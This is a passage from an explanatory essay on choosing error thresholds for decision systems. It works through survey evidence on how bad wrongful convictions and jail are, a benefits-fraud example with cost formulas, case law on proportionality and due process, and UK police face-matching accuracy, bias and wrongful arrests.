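Surveys of the public give less support to Blackstone than lawyers might expect. Uhl analysed the answers of 1,674 people in Germany in 2016 and found that 65% thought it worse to convict an innocent person, 21% thought it worse to let a guilty one go free, and 14% could not say. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports on US surveys of more than 12,000 people, in which 63% rated the two errors equally bad. Taken literally, that answer implies a 50% threshold for sending somebody to prison. Part of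 the difference between the two countries' results may come from the wording, since the German survey asked which error was worse.

These answers only rank the two errors. Uhl also reviews surveys that asked how many guilty people respondents would free to save one innocent person. American and Estonian students gave lower numbers for murder than for embezzlement or traffic violations, and a representative Dutch sample also gave lower numbers for more serious crimes. People seem to be thinking about the danger of freeing a murderer. Someone thinking mainly about the innocent defendant might have expected higher numbers for murder, because a wrongful murder conviction usually means a much longer sentence.

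The Wilson Center's researchers add that when a crime has happened, convicting the wrong person also leaves the guilty one free. For face matching, C_FP should therefore include the chance that police who arrest the wrong suspect will stop looking for the right one. This matters less for benefit fraud, because when an honest claim is wrongly flagged, there is usually no other culprit to find.

### Asking people to compare the harms for themselves

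Stevenson and Mayson wanted to measure directly how bad jail is compared with crime. Economists usually ask people how much they would pay to avoid something, but a rich person can offer far more than a poor one to avoid the same harm. So Stevenson and Mayson left out money and used a method they call relative harm valuation.

Stevenson described the steps in *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, a UVA Law podcast episode. Respondents first listed the hardest things about being in jail and about being a victim of crime, so that they had both in mind. They then chose between pairs such as a month in jail and a burglary. If they preferred the month in jail, they had to consider a year instead. After several choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. They did this for burglary, robbery and serious assault. All the questions were about the respondents themselves, because Stevenson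 and Mayson expected people to care less about a stranger facing jail, who they might assume had done something wrong.

*Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, an article by Stevenson and Mayson in The Appeal, describes a survey in which the median respondent thought one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Nearly a third of the sample said they or somebody they loved had been incarcerated, and their median answers were almost identical to everyone else's.

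If a month in jail is as bad as an aggravated assault, then *D* equals *V*, and a court could justify detaining somebody for a month only if doing so were certain to prevent an assault or something worse. Two weeks in jail would be about half as bad, so a 50% chance of a serious assault within those two weeks would be just enough to justify detention. Actual risks are far lower. In a 2010 study of COMPAS, 2.5% of the defendants in the highest risk group were rearrested for a violent offence within a month. A court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one such offence, and so would do about 40 times as much harm as it prevented.

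Newer tools may predict better than one tested in 2010, and many violent crimes never lead to an arrest, so the true risk was probably above 2.5%. But even if only one violent crime in four led to an arrest, the risk would be 10%. Detention would still do ten times as much harm as it prevented, so the conclusion can hold even with large errors in either number.

The survey itself is easier to criticise. Stevenson and Mayson wrote *Choosing Freedom*, published in Inquest, with Jane Bambauer and Andrea Roth, who had invented the same method independently. All four accept that people may be bad at imagining jail or an assault. The method also leaves out some of the harm that crime and jail cause, such as harm to families and neighbours. It is also unclear whose answers should count most. A median hides the people for whom a night in jail would be a catastrophe, such as somebody who would lose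 a job or custody of a child.

The answers may depend on small details of the question. Bambauer and Roth found that women were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison. In an earlier study by Nicholas Scurich, which Uhl reviews, participants chose between a day in prison and being assaulted by a wrongly acquitted offender. Women were more likely than men to choose prison. Scurich also found that 26% of participants changed their minds about which error was worse when they had to imagine suffering it themselves.

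Asking about other people can produce much odder results. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025) reports a survey of 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens passengers for criminals. Each respondent read a scenario in which the software wrongly flagged between 1 and 30 of 200 passengers, then said whether catching criminals or protecting innocent people's privacy mattered more. The researchers estimated from the answers that the public would accept about 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers and 22 per 200 sea passengers. The number of real criminals in the scenario varied from none to four, but this made no detectable difference to how many false alarms people accepted.

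Anyone weighing the two harms should accept more false alarms for catching four criminals than for catching none, so we can't derive a cost ratio from the Finnish answers. The researchers suspect respondents may have thought of false alarms as something that happens to other people. High trust in the Finnish police is another possible explanation, and a false alarm in the story only meant that officers examined a passenger's personal information.

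Relative harm valuation is most useful when both harms are large and fall on individuals, as in detention or payment scams. It helps the benefits agency much less, because respondents can compare a month without income with a burglary, but it is hard to judge how many people would have to lose 20p for the total harm to be as bad as either. The method also compares two harms within one person's life. Somebody who would rather be burgled than spend two days in jail has not agreed that the state may jail one person to protect another.

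### How the ethical views change the calculation

A utilitarian can use the formulas unchanged, provided all harms are measured in units of wellbeing. The taxpayers' £2,000 counts in full towards C_FN, however many of them share it.

An anti-aggregationist cannot use C_FN to set the threshold, because it adds up millions of tiny losses. The agency would instead cap the risk of severe errors and choose the loosest threshold within that cap. If nobody should face more than a 0.1% risk of wrongful suspension, the strict threshold passes at 0.05% and the loose one fails at 0.40%. The cap should apply to each group separately. If all 500 people wrongly suspended under the strict threshold were among the 50,000 recent movers, recent movers would face a 1% risk, and the strict threshold would fail too. Someone who judges by outcomes would set the cap at zero, or as close to it as possible without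 causing equally severe harm elsewhere.

Partial aggregation excludes harms that are too small relative to the competing harm before adding up the rest. If the money saved is worth 20p to each taxpayer, their losses are too small to count against a lost income, so C_FN falls to zero and the threshold rises to 1. The agency could then suspend only people it was certain had committed fraud.

If the savings would prevent evictions at £3,000 each, as in the earlier example, the £2,000 lost to each missed fraud would have prevented two-thirds of an eviction. Suppose again that a tenth of wrongly suspended claimants lose their homes and the others suffer hardship half as bad as eviction. The average wrongful suspension then does 0.55 times as much harm as an eviction, and the threshold is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.67), or 0.45. Since 46% of the claims between the two thresholds are fraudulent, the loose threshold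 is very slightly better. But if only a quarter of the savings would go towards preventing evictions, the threshold rises to 0.77, so the agency's spending plans can matter as much as its view of the harm.

### Caps, targets and staff limits

Many organisations choose a threshold without putting a value on either error, but their choice still implies how bad one is relative to the other. With calibrated scores, acting above a threshold *t* treats a false positive as *t*/(1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative, so a threshold of 0.9 treats a false positive as nine times as bad.

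A cap on the false positive rate is easy to explain and protects innocent people directly, but the cost it implies for a wrongful suspension changes with the base rate of fraud. With a cap of 0.05%, the invented agency suspends 500 innocent people and stops 5,000 frauds, which is worth doing if a wrongful suspension costs less than £20,000. If fraud became ten times rarer, the agency could still suspend about 500 innocent people under the cap but would stop only 500 frauds, which would be worth doing only if a wrongful suspension cost less than about £2,000.

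Targets for precision have a different flaw. Precision is an average over all the flagged claims, so it can be high even when many of the claims closest to the threshold are honest. The strict threshold's precision is 91%, which would meet a target of 90%, and officials might conclude that they value a wrongful suspension at nine times a missed fraud, or £18,000. But suppose that 4,500 of the 5,500 flagged claims are obvious cases, 98% of them fraudulent, and that the 1,000 closest to the threshold consist of 590 frauds and 410 honest claims. Suspending those 1,000 people saves £1.18 million, or £2,878 for each honest claimant among them. An agency that valued a wrongful suspension at £18,000, or even at £6,000, should not suspend any of the 1,000, even though overall precision would still be 91% if it did.

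Staff capacity often limits where the cut-off can be set. An organisation that can handle 5,500 cases may take the 5,500 with the highest scores, and *Adaptive Learning for the Resource-Constrained Classification Problem* (2022) develops methods for setting a threshold under such a limit. Capacity can also influence the threshold for review. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) proposes testing a ranking system by changing one detail about a person, such as their graduation year, and reviewing the system if the person moves far enough up or down. In its example, a threshold of 10 percentile points would send about 40% of the tests to review, and a threshold of 20 points would send about 8%. It chooses 15, partly to keep the number of reviews manageable.

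Staff capacity limits how low a threshold can be set. Wernick and colleagues calculate that the false alarms their respondents would accept in air travel would require about 140,000 manual checks a day across the European Union. But the number of staff doesn't measure the harm of a wrongful suspension. If the invented agency hired enough people to process 12,000 suspensions and used all that capacity, it would move to the loose threshold and so value the harm of a wrongful suspension at less than £1,714. It would be better to calculate the threshold from the costs first and raise it if there are too few staff. Spare staff are no reason to lower it, although they could investigate more claims without suspending anyone.

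### Different thresholds for mild and severe actions

A system can have more than one threshold. Stevenson describes how American courts use risk scores to choose between three responses: low-risk defendants go free, those at moderate risk need cash bail or electronic monitoring, and those at high risk stay in jail. Each response does a different amount of harm, so each needs its own threshold.

Suppose the benefits agency can also check a claim while continuing to pay it. A check costs £50 in staff time and inconvenience, whether or not the claimant is honest, and prevents 60% of the loss if the claim is fraudulent. The harm from a wrongful suspension is valued at £6,000.

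| Action | Expected cost | Cost if *p* = 0.02 | Cost if *p* = 0.8 | Cost if *p* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep paying | £2,000 × *p* | £40 | £1,600 | £1,900 |
| Check while paying | £50 + £800 × *p* | £66 | £690 | £810 |
| Suspend | £6,000 × (1 − *p*) | £5,880 | £1,200 | £300 |

Checking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above about 4%. This threshold comes from the second formula, since the check costs £50 for everyone and prevents £1,200 of loss when the claim is fraudulent. Suspending is better than checking only when *p* is above 87.5%.

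Without the option of a check, the agency should suspend anyone whose chance of being fraudulent is above 75%. Adding that option raises the threshold for suspension, because suspension now has to be better than a check as well as doing nothing. A claimant with an 80% chance of being fraudulent should lose their income if the only alternative is to ignore the claim, but not if the agency can check it first. Stevenson and Mayson similarly think jail is unjustified whenever a less restrictive measure would reduce the risk enough.

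The 4% threshold is right only if the mild action stays mild. If checks take three months, or the same honest people are checked every time they claim, £50 is far too low. The £50 figure also depends on the staff who make the checks being able to recognise an honest claim.

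## Checking the balance against the law

A threshold can do the least harm on average and still be unlawful. Under European human rights law, a public body that interferes with people's rights must strike a fair balance between the individual and the community. American courts weigh a claimant's interest against the government's when they decide what an agency must do before it stops a benefit. Neither test has a formula, so judges have to decide how much the number of people on each side matters. Some statutes also protect each person no matter how large the total harm on the other side is.

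### A court that declined to multiply

The Court of Appeal for England and Wales considered the question in 2020 in *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors*. Ed Bridges had been near South Wales Police's live face-matching cameras in a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. He was not on the watchlist, no officer spoke to him, and the software discarded his facial data almost at once. He argued that the police had still violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

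A public body can justify interfering with Article 8 rights only if its aim is important enough, the measure helps to achieve that aim, and no less intrusive measure would achieve it. The measure must also strike a fair balance between the individual's rights and the community's interests, which was the only requirement the two sides disputed. The lower court had noted that there were two arrests on the first occasion, and that on the second the cameras picked out someone who had made a bomb threat at the same event a year earlier. It weighed these benefits against the very slight effect on Bridges. His lawyers said it should also have counted the effect on everyone else at the two venues.

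The Court of Appeal disagreed. The effect on each of the others was as negligible as the effect on Bridges. The judges held that weighing these effects was "not a question of simple multiplication" and that an impact with very little weight does not become weightier because other people share it.

Parfit's reply to Taurek about adding up headaches applies here too. Someone who counts passers-by thinks that more people lose some privacy when the crowd is larger, not that each person loses more. The judges were right about the impact on each individual, but this doesn't settle whether 50,000 such impacts matter more than one.

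### How far the ruling goes

The remark about multiplication did not decide the appeal. Bridges had already won on another ground, because the force's rules did not make clear who could go on a watchlist or where officers could use the cameras. An interference without a proper legal basis is unlawful even if it is proportionate, so the judges did not need to discuss proportionality. Their reasoning on that point may persuade later courts but does not bind them.

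The judges also accepted that when somebody challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a law, it may be right to weigh the effect on everyone affected. Bridges had complained only about what two particular operations did to him. A threshold is more like a policy, since it applies to every case the system scores, so somebody challenging one could argue that its effect on everyone should be weighed.

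That might not help much if all the effects were negligible, because the judges separately rejected his argument on the point about multiplication. It would help more if other people had suffered worse than the claimant, because someone who had only walked past a camera could then rely on the harm to people whom officers had wrongly stopped.

The South Wales force's operating procedure capped false alerts at 1 in 1,000. The Court of Appeal quoted this cap but still ruled against the policy because it gave individual officers too much discretion. A benefits agency could have a similar problem if each regional office chose its own threshold without published criteria.

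### Adding up on one side only

The community's interest is also made up of many people's interests. When the police arrest a prolific shoplifter, shops lose a little less and their customers may pay slightly lower prices. If slight losses of privacy don't add up, there seems to be no reason why slight gains like these should. Yet Article 8 allows interference for the sake of "the economic well-being of the country", which almost certainly means a total across many people.

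Suppose the police can either scan 10,000 people and make two arrests or scan a million people and make three. If the number of people scanned doesn't count, the larger operation is better because it leads to one more arrest. The requirement to use the least intrusive measure would rule out the larger operation if both led to two arrests, but not if the larger one leads to more. The police could then justify scanning another million people for every further arrest.

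The court could be defended by arguing that the benefit may not be diffuse. Somebody who makes a bomb threat might kill people, and a partial aggregationist can say that no number of momentary scans is relevant to a death. On that reading, the court did not add up harms or benefits across people. This argument is a good defence of scanning for violent offenders but a poor defence of scanning for shoplifters.

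English courts have held that a scan interferes with Article 8 even if it is deleted instantly. They therefore can't accept another defence, that such a scan does people no harm, as a reason to give it zero weight. Someone who passes a camera on every journey to work may also care about the accumulated effect, even if each scan is trivial.

The invented benefits agency could total the savings from the loose threshold without noticing that it hadn't totalled the harm. It would describe the savings as a public interest worth £6 million, while each wrongly suspended claimant would come to court alone. The full saving should be compared with all 3,500 extra wrongful suspensions the loose threshold causes, because one lost income looks small beside £6 million.

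### The challenge to the Metropolitan Police

In April 2026, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the Metropolitan Police's September 2024 policy on live face matching. The claimants were Shaun Thompson, whom London police stopped after the software mistook him for his brother, and Silkie Carlo, who directs the campaign group Big Brother Watch. They argued that the policy gave officers too much freedom to choose where to use the technology. The two judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), found in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the policy's rules on purpose, place and watchlists constrained officers enough.

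The claimants did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, so the court did not have to decide whether the number of people affected matters. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) adds that they did not object in principle to scanning at major public events. When their barrister stressed how many innocent people the cameras scan, the judges replied only that the policy gives the public adequate notice of when the police will use the cameras.

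Holgate and Farbey repeated the Court of Appeal's remark about multiplication, but they also relied on the Metropolitan Police's own guidance, under which an operation is less likely to be proportionate the more people's rights it affects. The force therefore tells its officers to consider how many people are affected, which is more than the Court of Appeal required in *Bridges*. Its policy also allows watchlists for crime hotspots to include people suspected of theft or criminal damage, and the number of people scanned ought to matter most for those offences.

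The judges commented that adding names to a watchlist that can already locate some people causes no more intrusion on innocent people, but evidence in the same judgment suggests otherwise. The cameras scan the same number of faces, but in laboratory tests of the force's system, the false positive rate rose from 0.002% with 1,000 names to 0.017% with 10,000. A longer list therefore exposes more innocent people to a wrongful stop, which is a much worse harm than a scan.

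The judges accepted that a policy with discriminatory effects could be unlawful for that reason, but the claimants had barely argued the point. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues list discrimination and effectiveness among the issues the case left undecided, and ask who will check that match thresholds remain appropriate in real operations. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, also thinks the narrow framing of the challenge left significant questions unanswered. Even so, the law firm CMS, in its summary *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy*, expects much of the reasoning to apply to privacy claims against private companies.

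The judgment may not be final. Big Brother Watch backs Thompson in seeking to appeal (*Facial recognition fight support the appeal*) and was still asking for donations on 30 April (*Facial recognition fight is NOT over*, 2026). Anyone relying on the judgment should check whether the Court of Appeal has since taken the case. Parliament could also change the rules. Legislation was still pending in September, when the Met was preparing to install cameras across London's West End, according to IBTimes UK's *Met Police Pushes Ahead With Facial Recognition Rollout Despite Calls for Regulation* (2026).

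### Stopping a benefit in the United States

The US Constitution forbids the government to take people's property without due process of law, and American courts treat a benefit that somebody already receives as a kind of property. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court had to decide whether officials must offer a full hearing before they stop disability payments. It told judges to weigh:

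- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away wrongly, and how far further safeguards would reduce that risk
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguards would cost.

George Eldridge, whose payments had stopped without a hearing, lost the case. The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need, that written medical reports settle most cases, and that anyone who wins later receives back pay. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare may have nothing else to live on. An American agency that pays means-tested benefits is much closer to the situation in *Goldberg*.

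The two sides in *Mathews* disagreed about how often officials made mistakes. The reversal rate was 3.3% overall but 58.6% among decisions appealed to a hearing. Neither figure is the true error rate, because the first leaves out wronged people who never appealed and the second comes from people who had reason to think they would win.

To apply the test to the invented agency, suppose it could have an employee check every flagged claim before stopping any payment. Each check costs £50, the delay costs another £200 when the claim is fraudulent, and the checks clear three-quarters of the innocent claimants without clearing any fraudsters. As before, each wrongful suspension counts as £6,000 of harm.

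| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to check | 5,500 | 12,000 |
| Innocent claimants cleared | 375 | 3,000 |
| Harm prevented | £2.25 million | £18 million |
| Cost of checks and delays | £1.28 million | £2.2 million |
| Harm prevented per claim checked | £409 | £1,500 |
| Cost per claim checked | £232 | £183 |

The checks are worth having at either threshold, but the case for them is much stronger at the loose one, where a third of the people flagged are innocent. Per-claim figures are useful because the first part of the test concerns one person's interest, while the government's cost usually covers a whole programme. An official who compared one claimant's £6,000 with the programme's £2.2 million cost would wrongly reject the checks.

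The *Mathews* test does not determine where a threshold should go, but the safeguards it requires can affect that choice. With checks in place, loosening the threshold would wrongly suspend 875 more people instead of 3,500. It would still stop £6 million more fraud, at an extra cost of about £0.9 million. The net saving would be about £5,800 for each additional wrongful suspension, compared with £1,714 without the checks. An agency that values a wrongful suspension at £6,000 should still keep the strict threshold, although the difference is small.

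A weakness of the test is its focus on the ordinary case. The Court said that due process rules should suit most cases rather than rare exceptions, which amounts to judging a procedure by its average risk. Justice Brennan pointed out in dissent that after the payments stopped, Eldridge's family lost their home and furniture and were all sleeping in one bed. Back pay a year later does little for such a family. If the agency knows that recent movers face far more errors than other claimants, it should apply the test to them separately.

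The Court also warned that the cost of protecting people who are probably not entitled to benefits may fall on people who are. This is a fair point when an agency would pay for checks by closing a hardship fund, but a much weaker one when the money would come from general taxation at a few pence per taxpayer.

### Protections that do not depend on the total

In the European Union, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Stopping somebody's income clearly has such an effect. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and includes suitable safeguards. A benefits agency would normally need such a law, and could not avoid that requirement by showing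 that automation saves taxpayers more than it costs claimants.

Adding an employee who always follows the score may not exempt a lender from the EU's rules on automated decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend.

The UK relaxed its version of this rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Most organisations may now let software make significant decisions, provided they tell the people affected, let them comment on and contest the decision, and arrange for a human to intervene if they ask. Stricter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive information, such as health data. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in it, so it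 probably still counts if a clerk approves every flag without looking.

These British safeguards can come after the decision. Under data protection law, the agency could therefore suspend an honest claimant's payments first and have a person review the case only when the claimant objects. That is less protection than an American welfare claimant gets under *Goldberg*, and the claimant may miss the rent while waiting for that review. The agency would still have to comply with benefits law and human rights law.

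The police follow separate but similar data rules. Under the Metropolitan Police policy that Holgate and Farbey upheld, officers compare the two images after an alert, and an alert alone is not enough to justify an arrest, search or detention. The software therefore shouldn't decide alone what happens to a person, although officers may still trust it too much.

The EU's AI Act, which does not apply in Britain, has stricter rules for the police. Since February 2025 it has banned live face matching by police in public places except for purposes such as finding abducted people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes that the Act lists. Even then, national law has to permit it, and a court or independent authority normally has to approve each use beforehand. Officers also have to consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm they want to prevent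 and the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. The Act therefore takes account of the number of people on both sides of the balance, which the Court of Appeal declined to do in *Bridges*.

The Act also treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. Developers have to state how accurate these systems are and design them so that people can oversee them. Before first using such a system, public bodies have to assess who it might harm, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. These duties usually don't apply to a bank's scam filter, because the high-risk category for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud.

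None of these rules sets a maximum false positive rate. The high-risk duties were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for benefits systems, to 2 December 2027 at the latest. An agency should check the current version of the Act before planning around either date.

The EU's Digital Services Act has applied in full to online platforms since February 2024. When a platform restricts posts or accounts under its own terms, it has to act proportionately and with due regard to the rights of everyone involved, including users' freedom of expression. It therefore can't defend a threshold only by citing the amount of harmful content removed. Most platforms also have to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and they can't leave decisions on users' complaints to software alone.

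Very large platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also assess the wider risks their services create and consider how their countermeasures affect fundamental rights. The Act's preamble suggests asking whether a harm could affect a large number of people and how hard it would be to undo. A false health claim could affect many people because millions might see it. The harm from wrongly closing an account may be hard to undo if the owner runs a business through it and permanently loses customers.

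## Judging police face matching

Police match faces in two ways. In a retrospective search, software compares a picture of an unknown suspect, often from CCTV, with a database of photographs. In live scanning, cameras in a public place compare every passing face with a watchlist. Both methods give each comparison a similarity score, but they put different people at risk.

Live scanning can harm a passer-by who looks like somebody on the watchlist. Officers near the cameras may stop that person within seconds, but they can check the person's identity on the spot. A retrospective search can harm anyone whose photograph is in the database. That person may live hundreds of miles from the crime and may learn of the search only when police come to the door.

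In live scanning, the threshold is the score at which the software alerts officers. A retrospective search has two settings, according to the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025): the number of candidates to return, which might be as many as 200, and the minimum score a candidate needs. An officer can also search with no minimum.

### Why a ranked list always names someone

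The software ranks the stored photographs by how closely they resemble the picture submitted for the search. Without a minimum score, it returns the highest-ranked ones as candidates even if the culprit's photograph is not in the database.

The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's centre for measurement science, tested the software that British police use for these searches. When the person in the picture was in the database, the software ranked the right photograph first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches, or 99.9%. But suppose police run 1,000 searches with no minimum score, and the culprit is in the database for only 400 of them. The software would rank the culprit first in nearly all of those 400, and the other 600 would return only innocent people. The top candidate would therefore be wrong in about 60% of searches.

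A threshold allows the search to return nobody. This table applies the laboratory's error rates to the same 1,000 searches.

| Minimum score | Culprits found | Searches naming only innocent people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 600 |
| 0.70 | 399 | 196 |
| 0.75 | 398 | 79 |
| 0.80 | 396 | 16 |
| 0.85 | 390 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 368 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 finds six more culprits and produces 15 more searches that name only innocent people. Lowering it again to 0.75 finds two more culprits and produces about 60 more such searches. Someone who would accept up to five such searches to find one more culprit should therefore stop at 0.80.

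Real searches will do worse than this. CCTV images are often blurrier than the test pictures, which were mostly sharp. The police also have about 19 million photographs, compared with about 180,000 in the test database, and every extra photograph is another chance of a false match. If each photograph carried the same independent chance, a false positive rate of 0.2% in the test would become about 19% in the full database. The true increase is probably smaller because false matches cluster on certain faces, but it could still make a threshold that looked safe in the test unsafe in real searches.

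### Error rates for different groups

The test used pictures of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the police cadets. Some pictures were styled like custody photographs, and others were selfies or ordinary snapshots. The laboratory added a reference photograph of each volunteer to the 180,000 custody photographs, which included roughly equal numbers of Asian, black and white men and women. It then ran another 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph left out, so any match was wrong. The next table shows the percentage of those searches that returned a match.

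| Person in the picture | Threshold 0.85 | Threshold 0.80 | Threshold 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.0% | 0.04% | 2.4% |
| Asian | 0.2% | 4.0% | 18.6% |
| Black | 0.6% | 5.5% | 23.7% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% |
| Black women | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

At 0.80, the false positive rate was also higher for women than for men, and for people under 42 than for older people. The exact ratios are uncertain because only 60 volunteers were black women and there were hardly any errors for white people. But the gap between white people and the other two groups is far too large to be due to chance.

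A wrong match harms the person in the database whom the software picks out, not the person in the picture. The two usually belong to the same group.

At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group, but the search found 98% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91% of the white ones and 87% of the black ones. Missing a culprit mainly harms victims, so a police force that chose 0.90 would protect innocent people in every group but serve some victims less well than others.

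The ratio between groups can be a misleading guide to a threshold. The laboratory estimated who would come first if police searched for the same mix of people as they arrest and the culprit was never in the database. With a threshold of 0.70, only 13% of searches would return anyone. In 1,000 searches, a black woman would come first about 12 times, compared with 40 without a threshold, and a white man about 38 times, compared with 470. Both groups are safer with the threshold, though white men gain more. But black women, who make up about 1% of those arrests, would rise from 4% to 9% of the top candidates, which makes the bias seem worse.

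### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

British police forces search for faces among the 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database (PND). They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Wilding and Boffey used internal documents to reconstruct what happened when police chiefs changed the threshold, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

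In September 2024, the chiefs learned from an earlier review by the laboratory that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates British forces, ordered a higher threshold. According to its documents, this greatly reduced the bias. But the share of searches that produced possible matches fell from 56% to 14%, and forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads". The council reversed its decision the following month.

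At 25,000 searches a month, the higher threshold would have reduced the number of searches with possible matches from 14,000 to about 3,500. Whether the council was right to return to the lower threshold depends on who the matches in the other 10,500 searches were. If most were the culprit, the higher threshold was leaving thousands of offenders unidentified every month, but if most were innocent people, forces lost very little and the higher threshold mainly prevented wrongful suspicion.

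The laboratory's tests can't settle this. On its clean pictures, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 loses only about 7% of the correct matches, but in practice the number of searches with possible matches fell by three-quarters. Blurred images may give correct matches low scores, so the higher threshold may have removed many good leads. A large share of the leads may also have been wrong. The council could have found out by following up a random sample of the cases that scored between the two thresholds, but no published figures suggest that it did.

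The complaint about lost leads was still serious. Some of the culprits a search misses are rapists or murderers, and a missed match can lead to someone else's death. That is a good reason to use a looser threshold in a murder investigation, where officers have time to rule out innocent candidates, but a weak reason to use it in a shoplifting case. The council could have applied the cost formula by keeping the higher threshold for minor offences and lowering it for serious ones.

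The evidence available to the council was also lopsided. Forces could easily count the leads they had lost, but nobody had counted the innocent people who came under suspicion because of false leads. Wilding and Boffey report that forces ran more than half a million face searches on the PND between 2018 and 2024, and that the number of people police questioned after a wrong match is unknown. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest from such a search, though some may have gone unreported.

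The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey what threshold the police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's published results, the rate is 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and higher at lower thresholds. The operational threshold is therefore probably about 0.80 or lower, the range where the large differences between groups appear.

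The public learned of the bias only in December 2025, over a year after police chiefs did. The data protection regulator, the ICO, had not known either. Its deputy commissioner called this disappointing, since the ICO had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked for urgent clarity (*Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, 2025).

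### The human check and the arrest of Alvi Choudhury

The Home Office responded to the findings by saying that people review each match. A trained operator looks at the candidates and passes on only those who seem to match. An investigating officer then looks again and must find other evidence before acting. The department treats a match as intelligence, not proof, and says the software makes no decisions. The police have reissued their training and guidance, and the Home Office has asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the system.

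If these checks worked perfectly, a loose threshold would only take up staff time. The case for the looser PND threshold therefore depends on how often officers reject innocent lookalikes, and an arrest in January 2026 is a discouraging example.

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, was working at home in Southampton when police handcuffed him on suspicion of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, about 100 miles away. Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, report that he had never been to the city. He offered evidence of work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary, but police held him for almost ten hours and released him at 2am. Choudhury, who has a beard, says the suspect in the CCTV footage had none and looked about ten years younger. He also says the officers who came to interview him told him they could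 see from the pictures that he was not the suspect.

Thames Valley Police told Choudhury that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It apologised for his distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful, because officers had made their own visual comparison. That is a poor defence of the human check, because the officers saw the same resemblance that the software had found, so their agreement added little new evidence. They would have learned much more by phoning about the work meetings.

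Choudhury's photograph was in the database only because police had mistakenly arrested him in 2021, after somebody attacked him on a night out, and then released him without further action. They have now taken a second photograph, so he fears the software will pick him out again. His risk is much higher than the average for the British public, most of whom have no custody photograph. Deleting the photographs of people police never charged would protect many of them without changing the threshold, although it would also stop police from finding any who later committed a crime.

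In the same month, South Wales Police paid damages to a black man whom officers had wrongly arrested and held for 13 hours after another false match.

### A better algorithm

The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports tests of it on the same volunteers. At any threshold between 3052 and 3981 on Idemia's own scale, the algorithm found every person who was in the database and returned nobody when the person was absent, so the results were the same for all groups.

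Within that range of thresholds, the scores for right and wrong matches do not overlap, so there is no need to trade one error against the other. The trade-off returns outside it. At a threshold of 2010, about 5% of searches for absent people returned a match, and the rate was higher for people in their twenties than for those over 41. At a threshold of 7727, the software missed 5% of the people it should have found, and missed more black people than Asian people.

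The new algorithm is clearly better, but a perfect score on clear pictures and 180,000 photographs doesn't guarantee the same on CCTV images and 19 million photographs. Police will still have to choose a threshold, and should test it on real cases first. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026 and expected the system to be in use that year. The system was still under development when Choudhury's arrest became public.

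### Live scanning in London

The Metropolitan Police publishes much fuller figures for live scanning. Between September 2024 and September 2025, its cameras scanned about 3.1 million faces and produced 2,077 alerts. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that ten of the alerts were false and that the scanning led to 962 arrests.

The force gives its false alert rate as 0.0003%, which is ten errors divided by 3.1 million faces. The same ten errors make up 0.48% of the 2,077 alerts, a figure that is still low and is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop somebody. SW Londoner reports, based on the deployment records, that the share of alerts that were false fell from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

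The force uses a threshold of at least 0.6 and typically 0.64, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. It says the National Physical Laboratory found the system accurate at those thresholds and balanced between sexes and ethnic groups. (These scores come from a different algorithm, so 0.64 here is not looser than 0.80 in the PND.)

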